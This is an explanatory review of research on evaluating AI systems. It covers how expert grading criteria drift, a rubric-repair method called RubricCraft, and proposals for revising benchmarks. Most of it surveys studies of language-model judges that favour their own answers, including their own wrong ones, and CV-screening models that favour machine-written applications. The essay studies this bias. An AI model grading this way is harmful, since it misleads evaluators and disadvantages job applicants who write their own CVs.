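After reading the replies, the experts and lay users added criteria about what was wrong or missing. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply recommended them. This looks like learning, since she presumably already knew that these diets were unsuitable but had not thought to say so. The language models added no such criteria and tended to reward what the replies already contained, which could make a reply's mistakes part of the standard.

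The experts also based some of their criteria on the replies they were shown. None of them had written a criterion about visual formatting before they saw the replies. Afterwards, the dietitians averaged 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8, some modelled on bullet points in the replies. Szymanski and colleagues compare this with overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. But the experts may also have learned that patients and pupils struggle with badly laid-out replies.

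The study could not distinguish between the two explanations, because everyone who worked on a request saw the same three replies. A better test would show different replies to different groups and then have all the groups grade a new set. If the groups still arrived at similar criteria, or if the revised criteria predicted how well patients kept to their diets, learning would be the more likely explanation.

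Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and then, if there is enough money, check them against outputs. But one of Shankar's participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. Writing the criteria first seems better for auditing aims because it records what people wanted before a model influenced them. Anyone can then ask for a reason for each change.

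### Affected users and the choice of criteria

The lay users in this study are also an example of affected people helping to set evaluation criteria. Their participation changed what the criteria covered. Affordability, for instance, is separate from nutritional accuracy, but a patient won't benefit from a diet she can't afford.

Some of their criteria concerned the purpose of the system. In mathematics, the criteria differed on whether a tutor should solve the problem or help the student solve it. One lay user wanted the chatbot to guide students to the answer without showing the error straight away, and another wanted it to leave the rest of the problem to the student. A teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step, whereas one language model generated a criterion that the reply should break down the next steps.

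Szymanski and colleagues propose to collect lay users' criteria mainly during usability testing, when outputs already exist, and to use them to assess clarity, format and tone. This would take few resources, but it involves affected people only after others have set most of the standard. If Honneth is right that people disadvantaged by a norm have the strongest interest in questioning it, they should take part earlier.

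The study also falls far short of giving the public control over an evaluation. Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, and the researchers chose the requests. No working system adopted the criteria, and Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the criteria make scores more reliable.

### Finding faults by comparing attempts

Human graders are expensive, so researchers at Microsoft have tried to automate part of the graders' work. Their method examines how several attempts at a task differ instead of asking a person to grade them. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite criteria drift as the method's closest precedent.

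In one example, a user with a sales workbook asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The example includes three attempts at the task and a rubric with three criteria.

| Criterion | Attempt 1: uses formulas | Attempt 2: pastes in the totals as fixed numbers | Attempt 3: uses formulas, but restyles a header on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a column labelled Total | Pass | Pass | Pass |
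| Each total is correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other sheet is modified | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

Applying the rubric reveals two defects. The first two attempts get the same score, although only the one that uses formulas will update when somebody corrects a sales figure. RubricCraft calls a rubric incomplete when attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers. The third criterion also does not say whether restyling a header counts as a modification, so judges may reach different verdicts.

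A criterion is non-discriminating if every attempt gets the same verdict, as with the first two here. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat this only as a warning sign, since a good rubric may include a requirement that every attempt happens to meet. Finally, a criterion is unfair if it fails attempts that satisfy the task's stated intent. To find these, the system looks for high failure rates and re-examines the evidence to see whether the attempt or the criterion is at fault. One AI agent then rewrites the faulty criteria, and others test the new rubric.

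Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the benchmark's reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for a rubric that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from only the task and the original workbook.

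This improvement probably came from RubricCraft's more detailed instructions for writing rubrics and its access to the reference solution, which the simpler rubric lacked. Repairing the rubrics was not the cause, because in the main version of RubricCraft, which used a single attempt per task, they did about as well before repair as after.

In a separate, smaller test, RubricCraft compared attempts from all three models and revised 29 rubrics, 20 of them for tasks where the single-attempt version had found nothing to repair. AI reviewers checked 19 of those 20 revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be neutral and four to have made the rubric worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so comparing attempts can expose faults in an answer key. But some of the revised rubrics accepted a mistake that all three models had made, because the method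 relies on differences between attempts and cannot detect an error they all share.

RubricCraft also takes the stated intent of the task as given. If the third-quarter figures include sales that customers later cancelled, a Total column may mislead readers, but an attempt that adds the column still does what the user asked. Even the stated intent needs interpretation. The user never said the totals should update, but Hasanbeig and colleagues infer that she "plainly cares about" it. They are probably right, though someone preparing a fixed record for an auditor might prefer numbers that can't change.

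### Building revision into oversight

Regulators and standards bodies could revise their evaluations on a schedule instead of waiting for a failure. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue for this in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They expect every metric to decay because developers and models adapt to tests. Replacing an outdated benchmark with a harder one is what Argyris calls single-loop learning. Gasser and his coauthors want oversight bodies to also ask why the old benchmark seemed adequate.

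Their first proposal, reflexive oversight, is to regulate how people decide what counts as success instead of fixing a target in advance. In their hypothetical example, a platform's AI maximises user engagement and learns to promote divisive posts. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed, what would count as failure and who may raise the question. Their real example is US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI, which provides for a plan, written in advance, of how a device will change and how its makers will validate the changes. Such a plan is useful, but it mainly prepares for changes to the device, and a hospital could follow it for years without asking whether the device serves the right purpose.

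The second proposal is to use several metrics, chosen so that improving one can worsen another. The hospital could report both the share of enquiries that never reach staff and the share of patients who get the appointment they need. If the first rises from 60% to 70% while the second falls from 90% to 80%, managers can no longer call the chatbot's progress a plain success, though they still have to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

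The third is a sunset clause, under which an evaluation framework lapses unless someone shows that it still works. Defenders of a benchmark would have to make a new case for keeping it, whereas now it can stay in use until a critic finds time to critique it in detail. Gasser and colleagues list warning signs for reviewers to watch for between renewals, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best systems, leaks of test material into training, and scores that rise while real-world results do not. The last sign is the most relevant to the evaluation's aim, provided that reviewers look at results that matter to the people affected.

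Gasser and colleagues compare AI oversight with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was misshapen by about two microns. The contractor had tested the mirror before launch, but with badly calibrated instruments and no effective independent check. The comparison suits errors of measurement better than errors of aim. Everyone agreed that a telescope should produce sharp pictures, so the first blurred ones revealed the fault. But the hospital's managers could look at a chatbot that keeps patients away from staff and see nothing wrong.

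Regular revision carries a risk, because a developer whose model fails a test has an interest in calling the test outdated. Gasser and colleagues therefore want several evaluators with different incentives. Evaluators can also keep old outputs and grade them again under the new criteria, as one version of RubricCraft does after each repair. Suppose 70 of 100 replies from a hospital's chatbot pass in January, and 80 of 100 pass in June under revised criteria. If 78 of the January replies also pass under the revised criteria, then two points of the ten-point rise come from improvement in the chatbot and eight from the change in criteria. The hospital would then have to explain why the new criteria are better for patients.

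## Do models favour their own answers when they grade?

Revised criteria help little if the grader applies them more generously to some models than to others. A judge model might, for example, favour its own answers. Researchers have tested this against gold judgements, but their results vary widely, partly because models differ and researchers disagree about the right comparison.

### Better answers or a biased judge?

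A judge model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and we treat trusted experts' judgements as correct.

| | Judge's average score | Gold judgement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 8.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Other models' answers | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The judge scores its own answers 0.8 points higher than other models' answers, while the gold judgements put the lead at 0.6. It overrates other models' answers by 0.1 and its own by 0.3. Subtracting the 0.1 of general leniency leaves a self-preference bias of 0.2, a quarter of the original gap.

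Even the 0.2 could have another cause. The subtraction assumes that the judge adds the same amount to good and bad answers, but some judges spread their scores more widely than the experts do. If each extra gold point earns an answer 1⅓ points from this judge, a deserved lead of 0.6 becomes a lead of 0.8 without any bias. Researchers can check for this by measuring how fast the judge's scores rise with the gold scores on other models' answers alone. The bias would also disappear if the experts had underrated the judge's own answers by 0.2, which is harder to check.

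### Correcting for quality

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a judge favours its own answers by comparing win rates instead of points. The judge compares its own answer with another model's, in both orders, and the winner is the answer to which it gives the higher average probability. Three other models supply a gold judgement by majority vote. The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the win rate of the judge's answers by its own verdicts minus their win rate by the gold judgement.

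The correction can reverse a result. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave itself a win rate of 52.3% when it judged its own answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judgement gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's score for itself was, if anything, too low. Without the correction, Qwen would look slightly biased towards itself, because its win rate was only 50.0% when Llama was the judge.

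Model size seemed to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models make fairer judges.

A simpler explanation for the 41.7 points is that a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B may barely be able to judge. If it picked at random, it would choose its own answer in about half the comparisons, while against a far stronger opponent it might deserve to win only a tenth. Its DBG score would then be about 40 without any preference for its own answers. The scores near zero are also uncertain. In a check on 100 requests, human annotators agreed with the gold judgement on 74% of the comparisons, and the stronger model's win rate was 63% by the human verdicts and 66% by the gold ones. That three-point difference is larger than a DBG score of two points.

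Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores and also correct for leniency and spread. They fit a regression, a formula that estimates several influences on the judge's score at once. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* (only if the answer is the judge's own)

Here *a* is the judge's leniency, *b* its spread and *s* its self-preference bias. In the invented example, *s* is 0.2 if *b* is 1, and zero if *b* is 1⅓. The full version adds terms for the quality being scored and for answers by other models from the judge's family.

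Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to a source text. The same nine models then acted as judges. OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra credit, two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness.

The effects were small, around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. But a gap of that size separates strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of judge could decide which ranks higher.

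These human scores are a better standard than a vote of three models, but they are noisy. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, mostly because nearly every answer was good. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a judge's answers are better in ways that the raters missed, the regression counts the deserved credit as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found a similar pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in a different family, and again when they controlled for answer length.

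### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. A program can check the answers to these, which leaves no room for dispute about quality. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma (Google) families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. To measure bias, the researchers looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

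They asked how often a judge is right when it prefers its own answer, and how often it prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. A judge can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a judge is the one with the right answer in 95 of 100 pairs and prefers its own answer in 93 of them. In the other five pairs its answer is wrong, but it still prefers that answer in four. The judge is right in 93 of the 97 cases where it prefers its own answer (96%), but it also prefers its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

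Stronger judges made fewer mistakes than weaker ones, but on mathematics and general knowledge they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right about 97% and 95% of the time when they preferred their own answers. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

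This behaviour is harmful whatever its cause, because the judge rejects a correct answer. It is less clear that the judge is favouring its own answers. If a judge wrongly calculates the answer to a problem as 12, it will accept any solution that ends in 12, including its own. It will therefore appear to prefer its own answers on the problems it gets wrong, even though it would accept the same answer from any other model.

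Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control group to separate the two explanations. They define self-preference bias as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model.
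2. Measure the probability that the judge nevertheless votes for its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measure the probability that the judge votes for that.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In step 3, the question is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points higher than the roughly 34% for other models' wrong answers in the control group. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 32.9%, but the probability was nearly five points higher for other models' wrong answers. Without the control group, it would have looked biased towards itself.

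Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experiments, including those of *Beyond the Surface* and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They report that the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models.

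The apparent advantage of large judges also disappears with the control group. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, as expected from random picking. No bias remained among the Qwen models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. The bias was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B, so it increased with size, the opposite of what the DBG score had suggested.

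### How much bias the control group leaves

The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in apparent bias across the 50 experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, as seven of the eleven judges did on MATH500. These cases raise the average, but we learn little from them about the judges that do favour themselves. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a typical biased judge is only a tenth as biased as it appeared.

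The remaining bias was statistically significant in 28 of the 50 experiments, where measured self-preference fell by about 75% on average. Looking only at significant results exaggerates the remaining bias, but the largest cases are too big to dismiss. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points above the control group, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 62.0% to 19.3 points. These figures come from only 58 and 50 questions, respectively, because strong models make few mistakes. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B's self-preference fell from 43.5 to 22.9 points.

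The control group is imperfect because the judge and the third model may have made different mistakes. A judge that wrongly calculates 12 will prefer its own solution to one that ends in 15, because only its own matches that result. Some of the remaining bias could therefore still come from the judge's error about the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise.

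This method could also understate the bias. The control group can apparently include any model whose answer was also worse, even one from the judge's own family. If judges favour models from their own family, as *Play Favorites* found for GPT and Claude, subtracting votes for those models removes some real bias from the estimate.

"Uncertainty" may also be the wrong name for what the control group measures. The subtraction shows how much of the effect does not depend on who wrote the answer, and the result would be the same if the judge were firmly convinced that a wrong answer was right. To support their reading, Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly the judge split its probability between the two answers. The split was much the same whether or not the judge was grading itself, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that grading its own answer doesn't make a judge more confident,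 but it doesn't establish that doubt caused the wrong votes.

For everyday requests, translations and summaries, other language models decided which answer was worse. The results for mathematics, multiple choice and code are more trustworthy because they do not depend on such judgments.

### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of equally good answers rather than mistakes, so that quality gave a judge no reason to prefer its own answer. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

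Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the rate of these votes. The baseline was how often the judge chose one particular answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of about −23 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three had a bias close to zero. One of these three, Llama 3.2 3B, nearly always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, so its near-zero bias is weak evidence that it judged fairly. It chose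 its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline.

The study covers a useful range of models, but its measure of answer quality is imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal. Averaging their scores helps. When three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, mostly hard cases, their groups agreed with the models about whether two answers were equal 79.8% of the time.

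The baseline is a bigger problem. Subtracting it does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues believe it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the one they track, so a taste for length raises the baseline when they track the longer answer and lowers it when they track the shorter one. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This hardly matters to someone compiling a ranking, since the model gains an undeserved advantage either way, but it means the design cannot establish that the judge is responding to its own authorship.

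### Does a list of criteria prevent the bias?

Pombal and colleagues tested whether twelve judges favoured their own answers even when a program could verify the criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio of these two rates is 1 when there is no self-preference. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

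The ratios were higher for programming, where the judge had to read code and predict whether it would pass each hidden test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Such a ratio can look dramatic because the error rate it multiplies is small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, and 20 times an error rate of, for example, 1% is 20%.

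GPT-5 also writes good code, so its failures may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. The ratio was about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. Average difficulty cannot explain ratios that high, but they could arise if only GPT-5 misunderstood a problem, because it would write faulty code and then accept it for the same reason. The control group of other models' wrong answers to the same problem accounts for this possibility better.

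For HealthBench, the medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference rather than physicians' verdicts. They calculated how far each judge overrated each model, relative to that judge's usual leniency. The smallest Gemma judge, Gemma 3 4B, overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. The two Llama judges showed no strong effect. Llama 4 Scout overrated itself by 2.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias towards or against itself.

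The 10.9 points are the extreme case. Ten of the twelve judges were within three points of zero, and five of them underrated themselves. Part of Gemma's excess probably comes from the answers rather than the judge, since six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. Gemma was also the least accurate of the twelve judges. GPT-5's bonus is smaller but harder to attribute to its answers, because most other judges underrated them. Still, if GPT-5 understands medicine better than the panel of five models, some of its higher marks for itself may be correct. Checking this would require physicians' verdicts on the same replies.

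### Screening job applications

Self-preference can affect people as well as benchmark scores, because companies use language models to screen job applicants. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined what happens when applicants and employers use the same model. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written on a professional CV-building site before generative AI became common. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, each produced their own versions of these CVs. The models then acted as recruiters, comparing their own versions with the human originals and with other models' versions.

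Xu and colleagues held the applicant constant, since every version describes the same person's career, and controlled statistically for content quality. They still found a bias of 67% to 82% against the human-written CVs across the major models, and above 80% for GPT-4o, on a measure they derived from fairness research.

When both CVs came from language models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own versions to Llama 3.3 70B's by 69% and to GPT-4o's by 28%. GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own versions over other models'.

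Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations to estimate the practical effect. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If 20 in 100 human-written CVs made the shortlist, 25 to 32 in 100 model-written ones would. The disadvantage for applicants with human-written CVs was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

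These figures are worrying for applicants who write their own CVs, but they are weaker evidence of self-preference. A judge that likes any polished, machine-written text would prefer its own CVs to human ones but have no preference among models, which is how GPT-4o behaved. The right control would be the judge's preference for another model's version over the human original. Any additional preference for its own version would be self-preference, and there is direct evidence of this in DeepSeek-V3.

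Controlling for quality is also hard when the models have rewritten the text. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that algorithmic writing help improves CVs and leads to more hiring, so some of the preference may be for clearer writing. Whether clear writing should count depends on the job. An employer hiring a mechanic has little reason to reward it, and no employer should favour applicants for using a particular chatbot. In the simulation, the model's choice decides the shortlist, so the effect would be smaller where people read the CVs too.

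### Which judges are biased, and by how much?

In these studies, the same judge often favours its own answers on one task but not on another, so no single list of biased and unbiased models would fit them all.

| Judge | Evidence that it favours itself | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 points more likely to back its own wrong answers on MMLU (Roytburg and colleagues) | Bias of −15 points on equally good answers (Yang and colleagues) |
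| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code (Pombal and colleagues) | Bias of −23 points on equally good answers (Yang and colleagues) |
| Gemma 3 12B | Bias of 18 points on equally good answers (Yang and colleagues) | Underrated itself by 2 points on HealthBench (Pombal and colleagues) |
| GPT-4o | Small positive bias relative to human scores (Spiliopoulou and colleagues) | No consistent preference for its own CVs over other models' (Xu and colleagues) |

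Whether a model seems to favour itself also depends on whose ratings its own are compared with. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating other judges gave it on Arena Hard, a set of demanding user requests. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated itself 90% higher. *Play Favorites* had found that GPT-4o rates itself too high by human standards. Both findings can be true if the other judges overrate GPT-4o even more than it overrates itself.

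The best evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, with other models' wrong answers to the same questions as a control. In these tests, many judges have no measurable bias, and the most biased are about 20 percentage points more likely to favour a wrong answer if they wrote it. The effect on a final score is usually much smaller. If a judge's own answer is wrong in 10% of comparisons, and it is 20 points more likely to favour those answers because it wrote them, its overall win rate rises by two points. That could change the order of two closely ranked models but could not make a poor model look good.

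The size of the bias is less certain for advice, essays and summaries, where evaluators most need judge models. For these tasks, the regression on human scores is the most informative design, though it would be more informative if the raters agreed more often. Comparisons that use other models for the gold judgement are cheaper and cover more judges, but an apparent bias of a few points may come from the gold judgement itself. The judges in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using a newer one would have to measure its bias on their own task.

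## Why do models favour their own answers, and what reduces it?

Suppose a judge model compares two answers to a question about a short story and picks its own, even though that answer is wrong. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Why the judge picks its own answer | When it would also favour another model's answer | What should help |
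|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | It can tell that it wrote the answer | When it mistakes that answer for its own | Disguising the answer |
| Familiarity | The wording is what it would have produced | When the wording is just as predictable | Evening out the style |
| Belief about authorship | The prompt says that it wrote the answer | When the prompt wrongly credits the judge | Removing the label |
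| Shared ignorance | It takes the wrong answer to be right | When that answer makes the same mistake | Information about the right answer |

Only self-recognition and belief about authorship are favouritism in the strict sense, where an answer gains credit because of who wrote it.

### Recognising its own text

The best-known explanation comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers use "self-recognition" to mean only this accuracy and do not claim that a model has any idea of itself.

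They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further (fine-tuning) to pick out their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed one ability and measured the other. It is less clear what the training changed. As a control, they trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line relating recognition to preference. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning itself did not distort the relationship. But before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%, which pulls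 their average scores towards the middle. Practice at any comparison task might make a model pay more attention to the summaries and less to their order. Its recognition and preference scores could then both move away from the middle, even if neither caused the other.

The study also had no human ratings of the summaries, so the models may have deserved some of the credit they gave themselves. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully establish it. Two years later, Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to favour an inferior news summary when it was their own than when another model had written it.

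Newer judges do show a link between recognition and bias on some tasks. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On programming problems, when judges recognised their own failed code, they were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass it as they were to pass failed code from unrelated models. When they did not recognise it, they were only 0.72 times as likely. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, so the judges treated answers they recognised as their own about the same as those of unrelated models, and were harsher on their own answers when they did not recognise them.

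A judge may claim a piece of code as its own because the code looks right to it. An experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) suggests that this happens. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it correlated with preferring it (0.63).

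Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges got better at recognising their own answers, though they should have got worse if recognition depended on style. They also preferred their own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style to go by, they apparently claimed the answers they agreed with. Asking a judge which answer it wrote therefore partly measures which answer it agrees with, so a correlation between recognition and preference is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems.

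### Familiar wording

A judge could also prefer its own answers without recognising them, because it favours predictable text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. As a model reads, it gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives the two words of a short reply probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the reply used two rarer synonyms with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/40, its perplexity would be 20. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it writes by choosing words to which it gives high probabilities.

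Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' replies. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and checked how often judges and people chose each reply. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own replies about as often as those of other models, so authorship itself seemed to have little effect.

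This evidence has two gaps. Wataoka and colleagues had to omit GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, from the analysis because they could not obtain its perplexities. Also, one of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text more than people did but did not favour its own replies overall, so a preference for predictable text does not always produce self-preference.

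Other results also suggest familiarity is only part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues examined the quarter of outputs each judge found most predictable. If familiarity explained everything, judges would have treated their own outputs and those of others alike within this group, giving a ratio of 1. They nearly did on HealthBench (1.03) and on simple instructions (0.94), but on programming problems the ratio was 1.48. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compared answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in their preferences.

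### Being told who wrote the answer

In these experiments, the judge usually had to infer who wrote an answer, if it could. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead told the judge who the author was and varied what they told it. They also avoided differences in writing style by having the models select text instead of writing it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 sets of 20 one-sentence story ingredients chosen from a list of 200. The models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

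Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. But the other judges also gave many of these sets high scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the advantage fell to 0.18 points. It fell to almost zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores.

Next, they paired one of a judge's own sets with a set from another model that the judge had rated about equally. The judge rated each set twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of another language model. The same set scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and its true origin made no measurable difference. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus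 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label.

The effect was smaller when the judges rated research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. General leniency would not explain the lower feasibility score. The label may instead shift each score according to what language models are thought to be good at, though the experiment did not test this.

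Chae and colleagues read their results as supporting a broad version of the self-recognition theory, in which authorship matters once the judge knows about it. They take the results without labels as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model chose its ingredients in a distinctive way. This second conclusion is doubtful because every set used the same ready-made sentences, so no model's own wording could make its sets more predictable.

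The near-zero result is also an average across judges. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, individual judges typically differed from the average by 0.41 to 0.63 points, about as much as the effect of the label. Some judges may therefore favour their own sets while others mark theirs down.

Most benchmarks do not show the judge who wrote an answer, so authorship labels cannot explain the bias in blind tests. Labels matter more when a model reviews its own draft and the prompt identifies the draft as the model's own.

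### Sharing the answer's mistake

A judge that cannot solve a problem may mark its own wrong answer as correct because it repeats the error when grading. It would accept the same mistake from any other model, so this is not favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues used other models' wrong answers as a control, much of the apparent self-preference disappeared, though some judges still had a sizeable bias.

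Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-5, using only programming tests that both GPT-5's code and another model's code had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's, depending on the model. Test difficulty cannot explain this, because both programs failed the same tests. But they may have failed for different reasons, and GPT-5 may have accepted only the code that fitted its own misreading of the problem. Each comparison also rests on fewer than 250 test results, so the ratios are very uncertain.

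Wording and belief can both contribute to a judge's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations in their reading test, pairing the judge's wrong choice with the rival's explanation and the rival's right choice with one the judge wrote. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the right choice. Mahbub and Feng conclude that these judges prefer text they wrote even when it contradicts their original answer. But the stronger judges may simply write more convincing explanations, which would help the right choice whichever model was judging.

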